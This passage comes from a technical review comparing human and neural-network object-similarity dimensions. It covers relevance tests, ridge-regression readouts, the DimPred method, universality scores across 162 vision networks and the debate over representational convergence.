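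The semantic and visual labels came from the same raters as before, so this isn't independent evidence for the visual bias. If those raters mislabelled a few influential dimensions, the error would carry over to every triplet whose outcome those dimensions determine.

The relevance scores can also mislead when several dimensions support the same choice. Suppose two objects share two dimensions, each adding 4 to their similarity, and neither shares anything with the third object. The probability of keeping them together is 0.999. Removing either dimension lowers it only to 0.96, so each seems almost irrelevant, yet removing both lowers it to 0.33. The scores are also too low when the fit splits a property across several dimensions. If the animal dimension in the worked triplet were split into two identical dimensions that together gave the same similarity, removing one would lower the fire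 engine's probability to 0.38 instead of 0.15. Removing related dimensions as a group would reduce both problems.

The test also changes only the fitted embedding. It shows which dimensions the model needs to predict a choice, and a person or a network might reach the same choice in some other way. For networks, a more direct test is possible. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) describes a replacement test for comparing two networks. It represents the first network's activations as a combination of concepts, where each image has a coefficient for each concept. It then proceeds as follows:

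1. Predict the first network's coefficients for one concept from the second network.
2. Put these predictions in place of the original coefficients and leave all the other concepts alone.
3. Convert the result back into activations and pass them through the rest of the first network.
4. Compare the outcome with a baseline that uses coefficients predicted from the first network itself.

The comparison covers the activations, the category scores and the final category. If the second network represents a concept differently, but that concept hardly affects classification, the activations would change and the category would stay the same.

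A similar test could work for human choices. In the worked triplet, suppose the network's animal dimension, on the same scale as the human one, gave the lobster a loading of 0.2 instead of 1.2. Using this loading would reduce the similarity of the cat and the lobster from 2.4 to 0.4, and the cat would become the predicted odd one out, with a probability of 0.64. Repeating this over many triplets would show how many predictions of human choices are wrong when they use the network's version of a dimension. The removal test can't show this because it removes the whole dimension.

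### The same choice for different reasons

Relevance scores also let researchers compare the reasons behind a choice. Mahner and colleagues found that people and VGG-16 often agreed in both their choices and the dimensions behind them. But in a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice even though the dimensions behind it differed strongly.

In the worked triplet, a network might have no animal dimension but have one for intricate surfaces, with loadings of 2 for the cat and 1.2 for the lobster. If its other loadings matched the human ones, it would leave out the fire engine with a probability of 0.67, as the human embedding does. A count of matching choices would show perfect agreement. Only removing dimensions would show that the human choice depends on the animal dimension and the network's choice on the surface dimension.

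Such differences predict where the two will disagree. Given a cat, a lobster and a fur hat, someone grouping by kind would leave out the hat, while a system grouping by fur would leave out the lobster. Random triplets seldom separate two properties this clearly, since animals tend to share both a kind and a texture. A researcher can find informative triplets by searching for those in which the relevance scores of the two embeddings differ most, as Mahner and colleagues did for their examples. The researcher can then show new participants triplets chosen to separate the two explanations.

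It is harder to establish how often the reasons really differ. No human dimension has an exact counterpart in VGG-16, so the most relevant dimensions will nearly always differ somewhat, but two slightly different animal dimensions are hardly different reasons. A claim that the reasons differ is most convincing when the two dimensions correlate weakly and also have different kinds of label, such as semantic for people and visual for the network.

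### When dimensions split or merge

Matching assumes that one dimension in the first system corresponds to one in the second. VGG-16 has a dimension that people labelled both "green" and "organic", which might correspond to two human dimensions, one for plants and one for green things. If a network dimension were the exact sum of two uncorrelated human dimensions with equal variance, it would correlate at 0.71 with each. If each network dimension could be matched only once, one of the two human dimensions would have to be matched to a less correlated one and might appear to be missing from the network.

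When a network splits one human dimension into two, the comparison can produce misleading diverging images. Suppose people have one dimension for 200 animals, and a network has one for 100 of them and another for the other 100. If each dimension either applies to an object or doesn't, the human dimension correlates at 0.69 with each network dimension. The researcher would match it to one of them, list the other 100 animals as missed by the network, and find a network dimension with no human match. But adding the two network dimensions would reproduce the human one exactly.

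Some splits and merges nevertheless reflect real differences in similarity. In the network with two animal dimensions, an animal from one group shares nothing with an animal from the other, whereas in the human embedding they're alike. Merging instead makes objects more similar, so a brown plant and a green car become alike when a single dimension covers both plants and green things. A researcher can check whether a split or merge matters by computing the similarities that the dimensions involved produce in each system. If the similarities agree, the embeddings have only divided the same structure in different ways.

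In an extreme case, matching can fail completely even though the similarities are identical. The six-object example in the discussion of unique solutions had two embeddings with exactly the same similarities between different objects, but no dimension in one correlates above 0.5 with any dimension in the other. If these embeddings came from two systems, someone looking only at the matches would conclude that the systems disagree substantially, even though they treat the objects identically. This can't explain all the differences between people and VGG-16, since their similarity matrices correlate at only 0.55, but it could explain some of the poor matches.

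The human and VGG-16 embeddings have almost the same number of dimensions, which removes one source of splits, but one embedding may still represent some kinds of object in more detail than the other. For example, a network trained on many breeds of dog might have several dimensions for dogs and only one for furniture. Additive embeddings also can't mark one dimension as a finer version of another, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition can't recover features that encode concepts at several levels of abstraction.

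In their paper on SRF, Mahner and colleagues suggest fitting both systems at once with a joint factorization, which would estimate some dimensions that the systems share and others that belong to only one of them. Researchers would not need to match dimensions afterwards, and a plant dimension could no longer look different merely because two separate fits had divided plants and green things differently. They would still have to decide how different two versions of a property may be before they count as separate dimensions. If the model used the same animal dimension for people and VGG-16, the cages and mesh would have to appear as prediction error or in a dimension specific to the network.

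## Reading human dimensions out of network activations

The dimensions fitted to VGG-16's choices describe the properties that dominate the network's similarities. A property can be missing from these dimensions even if the network's activations contain enough information to predict it. Researchers can test for this by trying to predict the human dimensions from the activations.

### Containing a property and giving it weight

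Suppose a tiny network has only two activations, one that responds to animals and one that responds to fur.

| | Animal activation | Fur activation |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 5 |
| Lobster | 1 | 0 |
| Fur hat | 0 | 5 |

The dot product is 25 for the cat and the hat, 1 for the cat and the lobster, and 0 for the lobster and the hat, so the network picks the lobster as the odd one out. A person grouping by kind would pick the hat. The network's animal activation separates the two animals from the hat perfectly, but it has too little weight to change the choice. Multiplying it by 10 raises the dot product of the cat and the lobster to 100, and the hat becomes the odd one out.

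In a real network, many activations usually carry a bit of information about each property. Ridge regression looks for the weighted sum of activations that best predicts a human dimension. For dimension *j*, it chooses weights **a**<sub>j</sub> and a constant *b<sub>j</sub>* that minimise

$$\sum_{i}\big(y_{ij}-\mathbf{a}_j^{\top}\mathbf{z}_i-b_j\big)^2+\alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{a}_j\rVert^2$$

Here *y<sub>ij</sub>* is object *i*'s loading on the human dimension, **z**<sub>i</sub> is the network's list of activations for that object, and the second term penalises large weights. The researcher then predicts the loadings of objects left out of the fit and computes *R*², the share of the variance in those loadings that the predictions explain.

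Testing on unseen objects is essential. VGG-16's penultimate layer has 4,096 activations and THINGS has only 1,854 objects, so a regression without a penalty could probably fit any list of loadings, even random numbers, which it could not predict for new objects.

A high *R*² shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A low *R*² is harder to interpret because the information may be there but require a more complicated formula, or the relevant activations may vary so little that the weighted sum would need large weights, which the penalty discourages.

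### Results for single dimensions

Muttenthaler and colleagues applied this test to dozens of networks available in 2022, using 45 human dimensions from VICE. They also measured how well the networks' odd-one-out choices matched people's on each dimension. For this they discarded the triplets on which VICE mispredicted the human choice, so that a perfect model could score 100% instead of 67%. They then assigned each remaining triplet to the dimension that seemed to decide it, which was the one with the highest summed loadings for the two objects that belonged together.

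This rule can go wrong, because a dimension adds to similarity only if both objects load on it. Suppose a crown has loadings of 2.5 on a royal dimension and 1.2 on a metallic one, and a saucepan has loadings of 0 and 1.2. The sum is higher for royal (2.5 against 2.4), but the two objects are similar only because both are metallic. Removing one dimension at a time, as Mahner and colleagues later did, avoids this mistake.

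The networks did well on food and animals but poorly on royal and sports-related objects, mainly when they had been trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on captions, or on a much larger set of labelled photographs, did far better on both royal and sports-related objects. This is plausible, since a hockey stick and a swimming cap look nothing alike, and a network needs some other source of information to connect them.

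For most networks, *R*² was above 0.7 on the dimensions that matter most for human choices, and it generally declined for less important ones. Part of the decline may come from the human data, because fewer choices depend on the less important dimensions and their loadings are less certain. Comparing different networks on the same dimension avoids this problem.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted a linear probe, a single transformation of all the activations that makes a network's similarities match human choices as closely as possible. They fitted it to triplets from two thirds of the objects and tested it on triplets from the remaining third. The table shows the share of human choices that some of the networks matched.

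| Network | Raw similarities | After the linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| VGG-16 | 52.1% | 55.9% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14 version) | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14, trained on about 3 billion labelled photographs | 53.9% | 61.2% |

CLIP's raw similarities agree with people less than AlexNet's do, but after the probe is applied, CLIP's agree far more. VICE predicts about 64% of people's choices. The probe closes 81% of the gap between CLIP and that figure, but only 32% of the gap for VGG-16. Reweighting therefore removes most of CLIP's disagreement with people but leaves much of VGG-16's. The comparison slightly disadvantages both networks, because VICE was trained on other triplets containing the same objects, while the probe was tested on new objects.

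The same reversal appears in individual dimensions. With raw similarities, the best ImageNet network beat ViT-G/14 on a few properties, including tools, technology, paper and liquids, but in the regression ViT-G/14 had the higher *R*² on every dimension. Ranking networks by their raw choices can thus be a poor guide to the information they contain.

Training data and objective mattered more than network size, both for raw similarities and with the probe. But part of the objective's effect seems to be on the weighting. The probe halved the difference between two versions of ResNet50 trained on the same photographs with different objectives, which matched 52.8% and 47.7% of human choices before it and 56.7% and 54.2% after it. More data made little difference among the networks trained on captions, which all matched about 60% to 61% of human choices after the probe, although they had seen from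 400 million to 6.6 billion images.

Researchers have since tried to train models to weight dimensions as people do. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models to write a rationale based on the most influential human dimension before choosing. This raised the models' agreement with people to between 56% and 57% of held-out triplets.

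### DimPred

If a network contains the human dimensions, it can supply loadings for photographs that nobody has judged. Kaniuth, Mahner and colleagues (2025), in *A high-throughput approach for the efficient prediction of perceived similarity*, developed this idea into a method called DimPred. It works as follows:

1. Record a network's activations for the 1,854 THINGS photographs that people judged.
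2. Fit a ridge regression from the activations to each of the 49 SPoSE dimensions.
3. Predict the 49 loadings of each new image from its activations, and set negative predictions to zero.
4. Compute the similarities of the new images from these loadings, in the same way as for the human embedding.

The team tested 53 networks and correlated the predicted similarities with human ones. They compared DimPred with the raw similarities and with a reweighting method that gives each activation its own weight, fitted directly to the similarities. Raw similarities are at a disadvantage because, as *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) points out, they count every feature, including irrelevant ones.

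On the THINGS photographs, with the test objects left out of the fit, DimPred beat the alternatives for 52 of the 53 networks. Versions of CLIP did best. One trained on 2 billion image–text pairs reached a correlation of 0.888, and another trained on 400 million reached 0.887. Averaging the predictions of the best eight networks for each dimension raised the correlation to 0.926. These figures slightly overstate DimPred's accuracy, because the human similarities in this test came from the SPoSE embedding that DimPred learns to predict.

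Prediction accuracy differs between dimensions. *What is memorable across the Pacific Ocean shows evidence of prior learning*, a study of how well people remember images, used a similar regression to predict the same 49 dimensions from a CLIP model. The correlation between predicted and actual loadings was above 0.9 for 13 dimensions, above 0.8 for 33 and above 0.7 for 46. For the remaining three, the predictions therefore explain less than half of the variance.

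Kaniuth and colleagues then collected new odd-one-out choices for two sets of 48 images. One set had new photographs of objects from THINGS, and the other had objects not in THINGS. They also had 763 online participants rate images on the 49 dimensions, using a seven-point scale with an example image at each point. About 19 people rated each dimension. The table gives the correlation with the measured similarities.

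| Source of the loadings | New photographs of THINGS objects | Objects outside THINGS |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.804 | 0.838 |
| One CLIP network | 0.811 | 0.848 |
| One CLIP network and human ratings | 0.861 | 0.884 |
| Eight networks | 0.861 | 0.898 |
| Eight networks and human ratings | 0.878 | 0.900 |

The eight networks come close to the correlation of 0.90 that SPoSE reached for 48 objects, although the photographs and choices differ. DimPred also worked for three varied image sets from earlier studies, in which people arranged pictures on a screen or rated pairs. The correlations reached 0.81 for single networks and 0.84 for the eight together.

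Adding human ratings to the eight networks helped only a little, and neither gain was statistically significant. Adding them to one network helped much more. We would expect this pattern if averaging imperfect predictions simply cancels some of their errors, because the eight networks would already have gained most of that benefit. Kaniuth and colleagues conclude that the networks use largely the same information as people do when rating the dimensions, but the result shows only that human ratings add little to the prediction. People and networks could still arrive at similar loadings from different cues.

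DimPred did badly on five sets of 120 images that each covered one category (animals, cars, fruit, furniture or vegetables). The highest correlation was 0.54, and DimPred did worse than the simpler methods in most comparisons, according to the paper's main text. A figure caption reverses the counts, but one reviewer also understood the result to mean that DimPred did worse. The 49 dimensions come from choices among random objects, so they mostly distinguish categories. For these images, the raw activations often contained more relevant information than the human dimensions DimPred extracted from them.

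Other researchers have used the same approach to score large image collections. For example, *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* scored all 26,107 THINGS photographs on 66 dimensions, which improved predictions of brain responses.

### Prediction and explanation

The journal *eLife* published the DimPred paper with its reviews. One reviewer found the accuracy impressive but doubted that it gave new insight into how the mind or brain represents objects, since the 49 dimensions were already known. Another noted that many networks reached similar scores, which makes it hard to infer anything about a particular one. This reviewer also expected DimPred to fail on line drawings that people recognise easily. A third asked for noise ceilings, which are needed to tell how much of human similarity the method misses.

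In a provisional reply, Kaniuth and colleagues wrote that they had intended the method mainly as a resource, not as a source of strong insights into how networks align with people. They also promised noise ceilings where possible and a discussion of stimuli such as line drawings. Presenting the method as a resource is reasonable, because a researcher who needs similarities for 5,000 varied photographs can benefit from DimPred without knowing why it works.

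The reviewers asked whether a network could predict 49 arbitrary dimensions just as well. Shuffling the human loadings among the objects would leave the regression nothing general to learn, so it would fail on new images. But if the human dimensions were rotated instead, a regression with the same penalty for every dimension would predict the same loadings in rotated form. Rotation doesn't change dot products, so 49 rotated dimensions that nobody could name would give the same similarities, apart from the effect of setting negative predictions to zero. DimPred's success therefore shows that the activations contain the information in the human embedding as a whole, but not that the network divides this information into dimensions such as animal-related, metallic and red.

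### What this means for visual bias

Mahner and colleagues derived their dimensions from dot products of the activations, so the visual bias they found in VGG-16 and four other networks reflects how much visual properties contribute to those dot products. A network can have this bias and still contain the semantic properties that people use.

A network can rely on a property that accounts for little of the variance in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify artificial inputs by two properties, one simple and one complex. It classified new inputs perfectly by both, but in the penultimate layer the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complex one for only about 5%. A comparison of similarities made this network look almost the same as one that had learned only the simple property.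 The gap in variance arose partly because networks learn simple properties first, and training on the complex property first narrowed it. If an object's appearance is easier to learn than what kind of thing it is, a visual bias could arise in the same way, though nobody has shown that this happened in VGG-16.

Trained vision models can also predict human judgments well without arranging images as people do. In *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, Tan and Deng (2026) predicted people's ratings of Berlin street scenes with correlations of up to 0.87. The best predictor was among the models whose image similarities agreed least with the viewers' brain responses.

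Mahner and colleagues mostly describe their result as a difference in relative weight, which their evidence supports. But they also write that the highest layers kept strong visual biases "for solving the tasks they had been trained on". Dot products can't show that the biases serve this purpose, because a classifier's final layer applies its own weights to the penultimate activations to select a category, much as a regression does, and so can amplify a property that hardly affects the dot products.

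A high *R*² on a semantic dimension also calls for caution, because a regression might predict the animal dimension by adding up visual evidence of fur, eyes and legs. Testing the regression on line drawings or photographs of stuffed toys would help show whether the prediction depends on such cues.

Anyone who reports a visual bias should therefore also report how well the activations predict each human dimension. If a semantic dimension has a high *R*² but little influence on the network's choices, the network underweights it relative to people. If its *R*² is low in this network but high in others, the information is probably missing from this network's activations or hard to extract from them. To find out whether the network uses the property for its own task, researchers would also need to change the relevant activations and see whether its classifications change.

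## Comparing dimensions across many vision models

In their 2026 study of 162 networks, Mahner and colleagues measured how consistently each dimension of one network reappears in the others. This can show whether a dimension is typical of vision models or peculiar to one network, which comparing a single network with people can't. The set has 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers (which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another), 9 networks of a simpler patch-based design called MLP-Mixer, and 3 hybrids. Some learned from category labels, some from captions and some from images alone.

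### From activations to 50 dimensions

The team processed every network in the same way:

1. Record the penultimate-layer activations for 22,248 THINGS photographs, 12 of each object.
2. Convert the distance between each two photographs into a similarity between 0 and 1, using the kernel described in the discussion of stability.
3. Factorize these similarities into 50 non-negative dimensions, as SRF does, but without a mask, because every similarity is known.
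4. Repeat the fit from five random starts and keep the run that agrees best with the others.

With the chosen kernel widths, similarity falls quickly as distance grows. It is only 0.04 to 0.14 for two photographs at the median distance, compared with 0.46 to 0.61 for two at half that distance. The dimensions therefore mainly describe which photographs are close together.

Every network got 50 dimensions, even if another number suited it better. Using the same number lets each dimension have exactly one partner in every other network, but it may split a property across several dimensions in some networks and merge properties into one dimension in others. The choice of 50 seems to matter little for comparing whole networks. With 10, 30 or 100 dimensions, the networks' universality ranking correlated at 0.93 or more with the ranking from 50 dimensions, although agreement was lower with 200.

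### The universality score

For each pair of networks, the team matched the dimensions one-to-one and computed the squared cosine similarity of each matched pair:

$$s(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{v})^2}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}$$

Suppose two dimensions each apply equally to 1,000 photographs and share 700 of them. Their cosine similarity is 0.7, so the score is 0.49. Two unrelated dimensions of this size would share about 45 photographs, for a score of 0.002. But if two unrelated dimensions each apply to half of all the photographs, they share a quarter of the full set by chance and score 0.25.

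The chance correction described earlier removes this advantage of broad dimensions. Scores below the baseline from shuffled photographs become zero. In the example, a score of 0.49 would hardly change for the narrow dimensions but would drop to about 0.32 for the broad ones.

The universality score of dimension *k* in network *m* is the average corrected score *s̃* over the 161 other networks:

$$u_{m,k} = \frac{1}{161}\sum_{m'\neq m}\tilde{s}\big(\mathbf{w}_{m,k},\,\mathbf{w}_{m',\pi(k)}\big)$$

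Here *π*(*k*) is the partner of dimension *k* in network *m′*. Scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54. Refitting the same network gave a median agreement of 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of that ceiling. Only the random start of the factorization changed between those fits. Training the same kind of network again would probably produce lower agreement, and so a lower ceiling.

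A dimension with an average score of 0.54 could reappear almost exactly in somewhat more than half of the networks and be absent from the rest, or it could reappear in all of them in an altered form. The distribution of its 161 scores would distinguish these cases, so it is worth checking when interpreting a particular dimension.

In 80% of the networks, at least one dimension was in the top quarter of all 8,100 universality scores and at least one was in the bottom quarter. The ranking of networks by average universality stayed similar when the team used different photographs of objects in cluttered scenes (a correlation of 0.81) and when they kept only a random fifth of the networks (typically 0.97).

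To see how much of the agreement depends on learning, the team ran the same analysis on random noise, the pixels of the photographs and 79 untrained networks.

| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| The 162 networks | One another | 0.196 |
| Random noise | The 162 networks | 0.030 |
| Main components of the pixels | The 162 networks | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks | The 162 networks | 0.047 |
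| Untrained networks | One another | 0.223 |

Noise scores slightly above zero because about 5% of chance matches exceed the baseline. The last two rows show that dimensions match across untrained networks at least as well as across trained ones, so a high universality score alone is not evidence of learning. However, the dimensions that untrained networks share differ from those that trained networks share.

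### What the shared dimensions are about

The online raters labeled 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no common property in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal. They labeled 80% of the most universal dimensions semantic or mixed and about 16% visual. The visual share was roughly constant across all levels of universality.

Mahner and colleagues checked this result with a measure that needs no raters. Each object has 12 photographs, so they could split the variance of a dimension's loadings into variance between objects and variance among photographs of the same object. A dimension for dogs varies mostly between objects, because all the dog photographs have high loadings, while a dimension for white backgrounds varies among photographs of the same object. The proportion of variance that was between objects correlated with universality at 0.63.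 It was about 78% for the most universal tenth of dimensions and 29% for the least universal tenth.

(In the revised paper, a figure caption misprints "within" for "between" when it describes the most universal group. The main text has it right, as does the caption in the first version by Mahner and colleagues.)

With random loadings, about 8% of the variance would be between objects, so even the least universal dimensions contain some information about what an object is. But a high share doesn't prove that a dimension is semantic, because a dimension for yellow would also give most photographs of bananas similar loadings.

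Predictions from text help with this problem. A dimension's universality correlated at 0.62 with how well BERT's word embeddings predicted it, and at 0.68 with how well distances in WordNet predicted it. The correlation was 0.00 for predictions from simple image statistics and 0.01 for predictions from an untrained network's first layer. Colour and similar properties are therefore unlikely to explain the result, because a dimension for yellow should be easier to predict from image statistics than from the names of objects.

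We would most expect to find categories in the penultimate layer, so the team also analysed three earlier depths and collected new labels for 2,098 dimensions. Near the input, raters called only 3% of dimensions semantic and 14% mixed. More universal dimensions were easier to interpret at every depth, but universality correlated much less with semantic content in early layers (0.26) than in the penultimate layer (0.61). The finding that networks mostly share semantic dimensions therefore applies mainly to their later layers.

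### Architecture, data, size and training task

A network's average universality was unrelated to its number of parameters (correlation 0.08) and to its accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs (−0.04). The team then compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect. The *p*-values in the table are corrected for multiple tests.

| What differed | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
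| Architecture | 64 trained to classify ImageNet photographs | No significant difference (*p* = 0.33) |
| Training task | 23 with the same architecture and images | Clear difference (*p* < 0.001) |
| Method of learning without labels | 10 with the same architecture and images | Higher for contrastive methods, but not significant (*p* = 0.065) |
| Use of captions | 9 transformers trained on the same collection | Lower with captions alone, but not significant (*p* = 0.43) |
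| Size of the ImageNet training set | 12, matched by architecture | No difference (*p* > 0.99) |

The clear difference was among the Taskonomy networks, which each learned a different visual task. Networks that learned to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions. Those that learned about three-dimensional structure came next, followed by those that learned other geometric tasks and two-dimensional tasks. The network that learned to remove noise from images had the lowest score. The type of task explained an estimated 60% of the variance among these networks.

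Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. The evidence supports this, but it doesn't show that the other choices have no effect. The contrastive methods, which mostly learn by matching altered versions of the same photograph, were ahead by 1.76 standard deviations. This very large difference missed significance largely because the comparison included only ten networks. The comparison of captions included even fewer.

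Training on a narrow range of images may also lower a network's universality. Even the Taskonomy networks for classification averaged only about 0.12, well below the average of 0.196 for the whole set. In a separate group of four networks with the same architecture and objective, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, the one trained on scenes 0.086, and the two trained on varied objects 0.102 and 0.106. The face dataset was more than twice as large as ImageNet, so a shortage of images can't explain its low score. Universality varied unusually little among seven CLIP models trained on different large collections from the web, so the choice of collection seems to make little difference once the images are diverse.

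### Shared dimensions and human choices

To test whether universal dimensions matter for how people judge similarity, the team used each network's 50 dimensions to predict 4.58 million odd-one-out choices. Networks whose dimensions were more universal on average predicted the choices better, with a correlation of 0.76 across networks. They were also better at predicting recordings from monkey visual cortex, which a later section covers.

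The team then split each network's dimensions into a more universal half and a less universal half. The universal half predicted 42% of human choices and the other half 37%, where guessing gives 33%. All 50 dimensions together averaged about 44% in trained networks, so the universal half alone provides roughly four fifths of the improvement over guessing. But 44% is less than a third of the way from guessing to the 67% noise ceiling, so the shared dimensions leave most of what is predictable in human choices unexplained.

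Categories explain part of the correlation with human choices, which dropped from 0.76 to 0.58 after the team adjusted for how much of each network's variance lay between objects.

The correlation across networks can arise partly from the photographs and from architecture, without any learning, because it also appears in untrained networks. These predicted only 35.2% of choices, barely better than guessing, but those that shared more dimensions with other untrained networks predicted more of them (a correlation of 0.67). The comparison of the two halves is more convincing because it holds the network constant.

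### Further training on human similarity

The correlation does not show whether making a network more human-like would also make it more universal. Nine models that had received further training on human similarity made it possible to test this. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained these models by distillation, making them imitate a teacher model that had been adjusted to fit human similarity judgments.

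Mahner and colleagues compared the nine models before and after this training. Universality rose in eight of them, and its average rose from 0.203 to 0.258. The share of human choices the models predicted rose from 48.0% to 57.9%.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation across networks because it measures change within the same models. Still, the average increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.011 to 0.100. The models were also trained to imitate a teacher network, whose own dimensions may be fairly universal for reasons unrelated to people. Training the same nine models to imitate the teacher as it was before its adjustment would separate the effect of the adjustment from the effect of imitating the teacher.

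### Semantic dimensions and visual bias

These results are compatible with the visual bias that Mahner and colleagues found in VGG-16. Universality measures how widely networks share a dimension, while the visual bias concerns the mixture of dimensions within one network. The two findings would conflict only if shared dimensions dominated each network's similarities, but the removal test on these networks showed that model-specific dimensions matter about as much to those similarities as universal ones.

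Suppose ten networks share 20 dimensions, and each also has 30 of its own. A search for dimensions that recur across networks will find the 20 shared ones but not the 300 that each appear in only one network. Yet if all dimensions contribute equally, the 30 specific ones account for most of the object similarity within each network.

This explains how both findings can be true, but it doesn't establish that the model-specific dimensions are visual. The paper describes them as capturing lower-level visual properties, but raters mostly found nothing in common among these dimensions' images, and image statistics predicted the dimensions no better than they predicted the universal ones. It is safer to describe the model-specific dimensions as less semantic and harder to interpret, though some may be visual in ways that raters overlooked.

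The two studies also count mixed dimensions on opposite sides, so a dimension for green plants would support both conclusions.

### Shared dimensions by another route

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, had already found shared dimensions with a different method. They examined more than 200,000 principal components from many layers. These components are not constrained to be sparse or non-negative. They used regression to predict each component's values from all the sampled layers of another network, and defined the component's universality as the median correlation between predicted and actual values across the other networks.

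They did this separately for 20 copies of one network with different random starts, 19 networks with different architectures, and 9 networks with different training tasks. In each group, most components scored near zero, but a few scored close to 1.

The highest scores are closer to 1 than in the 162-network study partly because the criterion is easier to meet. A regression can combine many activations to reconstruct a component, so a property counts as shared even if another network splits it. One-to-one matching would penalise that split. The two approaches still rank dimensions similarly. When Mahner and colleagues replaced their matching with a regression, the new scores correlated at 0.82 with the original ones. The studies aren't fully independent, since Bonner is an author of both.

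The shared dimensions also partly reflect how people describe images. Chen and Bonner computed image similarities from the 100 most universal components in the penultimate layers of networks trained on different tasks, then compared them with similarities between the images' written captions. The correlation was 0.37, against 0.00 for the 100 least universal components and 0.05 for universal components of untrained networks, which mostly reflected coarse patterns of light and dark. Because the comparison used all 100 components together, it doesn't show that any one of them has a clear meaning.

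The studies seem to disagree about whether more universal dimensions are more important to a network's similarities. Chen and Bonner's universal components tended to have high variance, which makes them important. Chen and Bonner could also reduce a network to its 5 or 10 most universal components without lowering its similarity to brain scans. In the 162-network study, however, universality was almost unrelated to a dimension's importance. The range of dimensions in each study probably explains much of the difference. Chen and Bonner kept every component, including thousands with very little variance, whereas a factorization into 50 dimensions leaves out most of these weak patterns.

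Mineault (2026) makes a related point about comparing networks with the brain in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*: measures weighted by variance are barely affected by a network's many weaker dimensions, so a few shared dimensions can exist alongside many model-specific ones.

### The dispute over convergence

The wider debate is about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a common model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text.

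In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that much of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from two flaws in measurement. First, common measures that compare all pairs of images give unrelated networks scores above zero, and these scores rise as the number of activations in a layer (its width) grows relative to the number of images. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the best match. This takes 576 comparisons for two 24-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks, and the extra chances of a high score make larger networks look more alike even if they aren't.

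To correct for this, they shuffle the images of one network many times, repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, and count only similarity above the level that shuffling produces. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA, a common measure of overall similarity, and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both models.

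Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them. They see this as refining the hypothesis, not refuting it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the interpretation remains open, because the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in whether they cover near or distant items.

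The 162-network study largely avoids both flaws. It compares one layer per network, uses over 22,000 photographs and corrects every score by shuffling. Its kernel also emphasises close neighbours, where Gröger and colleagues still found agreement. But the study does not support the idea that better networks converge more, since universality was unrelated to size or accuracy.

Another objection is that similar architectures could produce similar representations without any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, with CKA scores of 0.864 and 0.612. The vision results show a similar pattern, with scores of 0.223 for untrained networks and 0.196 for trained ones. In vision, however, training also replaces one set of shared dimensions with another that predicts human choices much better, a change that an overall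 score can't reveal.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what networks converge to. The 162-network study suggests that, for photographs of everyday objects, they converge largely on kinds of object.

That answer depends on which networks are in the set. Chen and Bonner point out that if researchers trained many networks to count red pixels, the red-pixel dimension would have a high universality score. In the 162-network study, at least 64 networks learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their set favours tasks people find useful. Semantic dimensions might be common because any good vision system needs them, or because people keep training networks to name objects. It would help to distinguish these explanations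 if researchers took the networks that never learned from labels or captions and scored them only against one another.

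## Dimensions from the choices of language and multimodal models

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. A multimodal model also accepts images. Both can answer questions, so researchers can give them the odd-one-out task in much the same form as they give it to people. The model receives an instruction with three object names or three pictures and writes its answer, whereas researchers calculated VGG-16's choices by applying a formula to its activations.

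### Asking for a choice instead of computing one

To compute choices, researchers need a model's activations, which companies rarely release for commercial models. They also have to pick a layer and a similarity measure. Prompting the model to choose requires none of these, and the whole model contributes to the choice, including whatever it has learned about following instructions. The prompt can tell the model to focus on the object, as the instructions to human participants did. But the answer may depend on the wording of the question or the order of the objects.

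In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Du, Fu and colleagues compared the two methods on two small open models from 2024. For each method, they built a similarity matrix of 48 THINGS objects and correlated it with the human matrix.

| Model | Prompted choices with people | Computed choices with people | Prompted with computed |
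|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (text only) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-VL (images and text) | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The two methods measure different things, even within one model. But method explains only part of the large gap for Qwen2-VL, because the computed choices used just the part of the model that processes images, while the prompted choices used the whole model.

### The 66 dimensions of GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision

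For their main study, Du and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which accepts only text, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which accepts images. Both date from 2023 and are several generations old. Each model judged the same 4.7 million triplets as the human participants.

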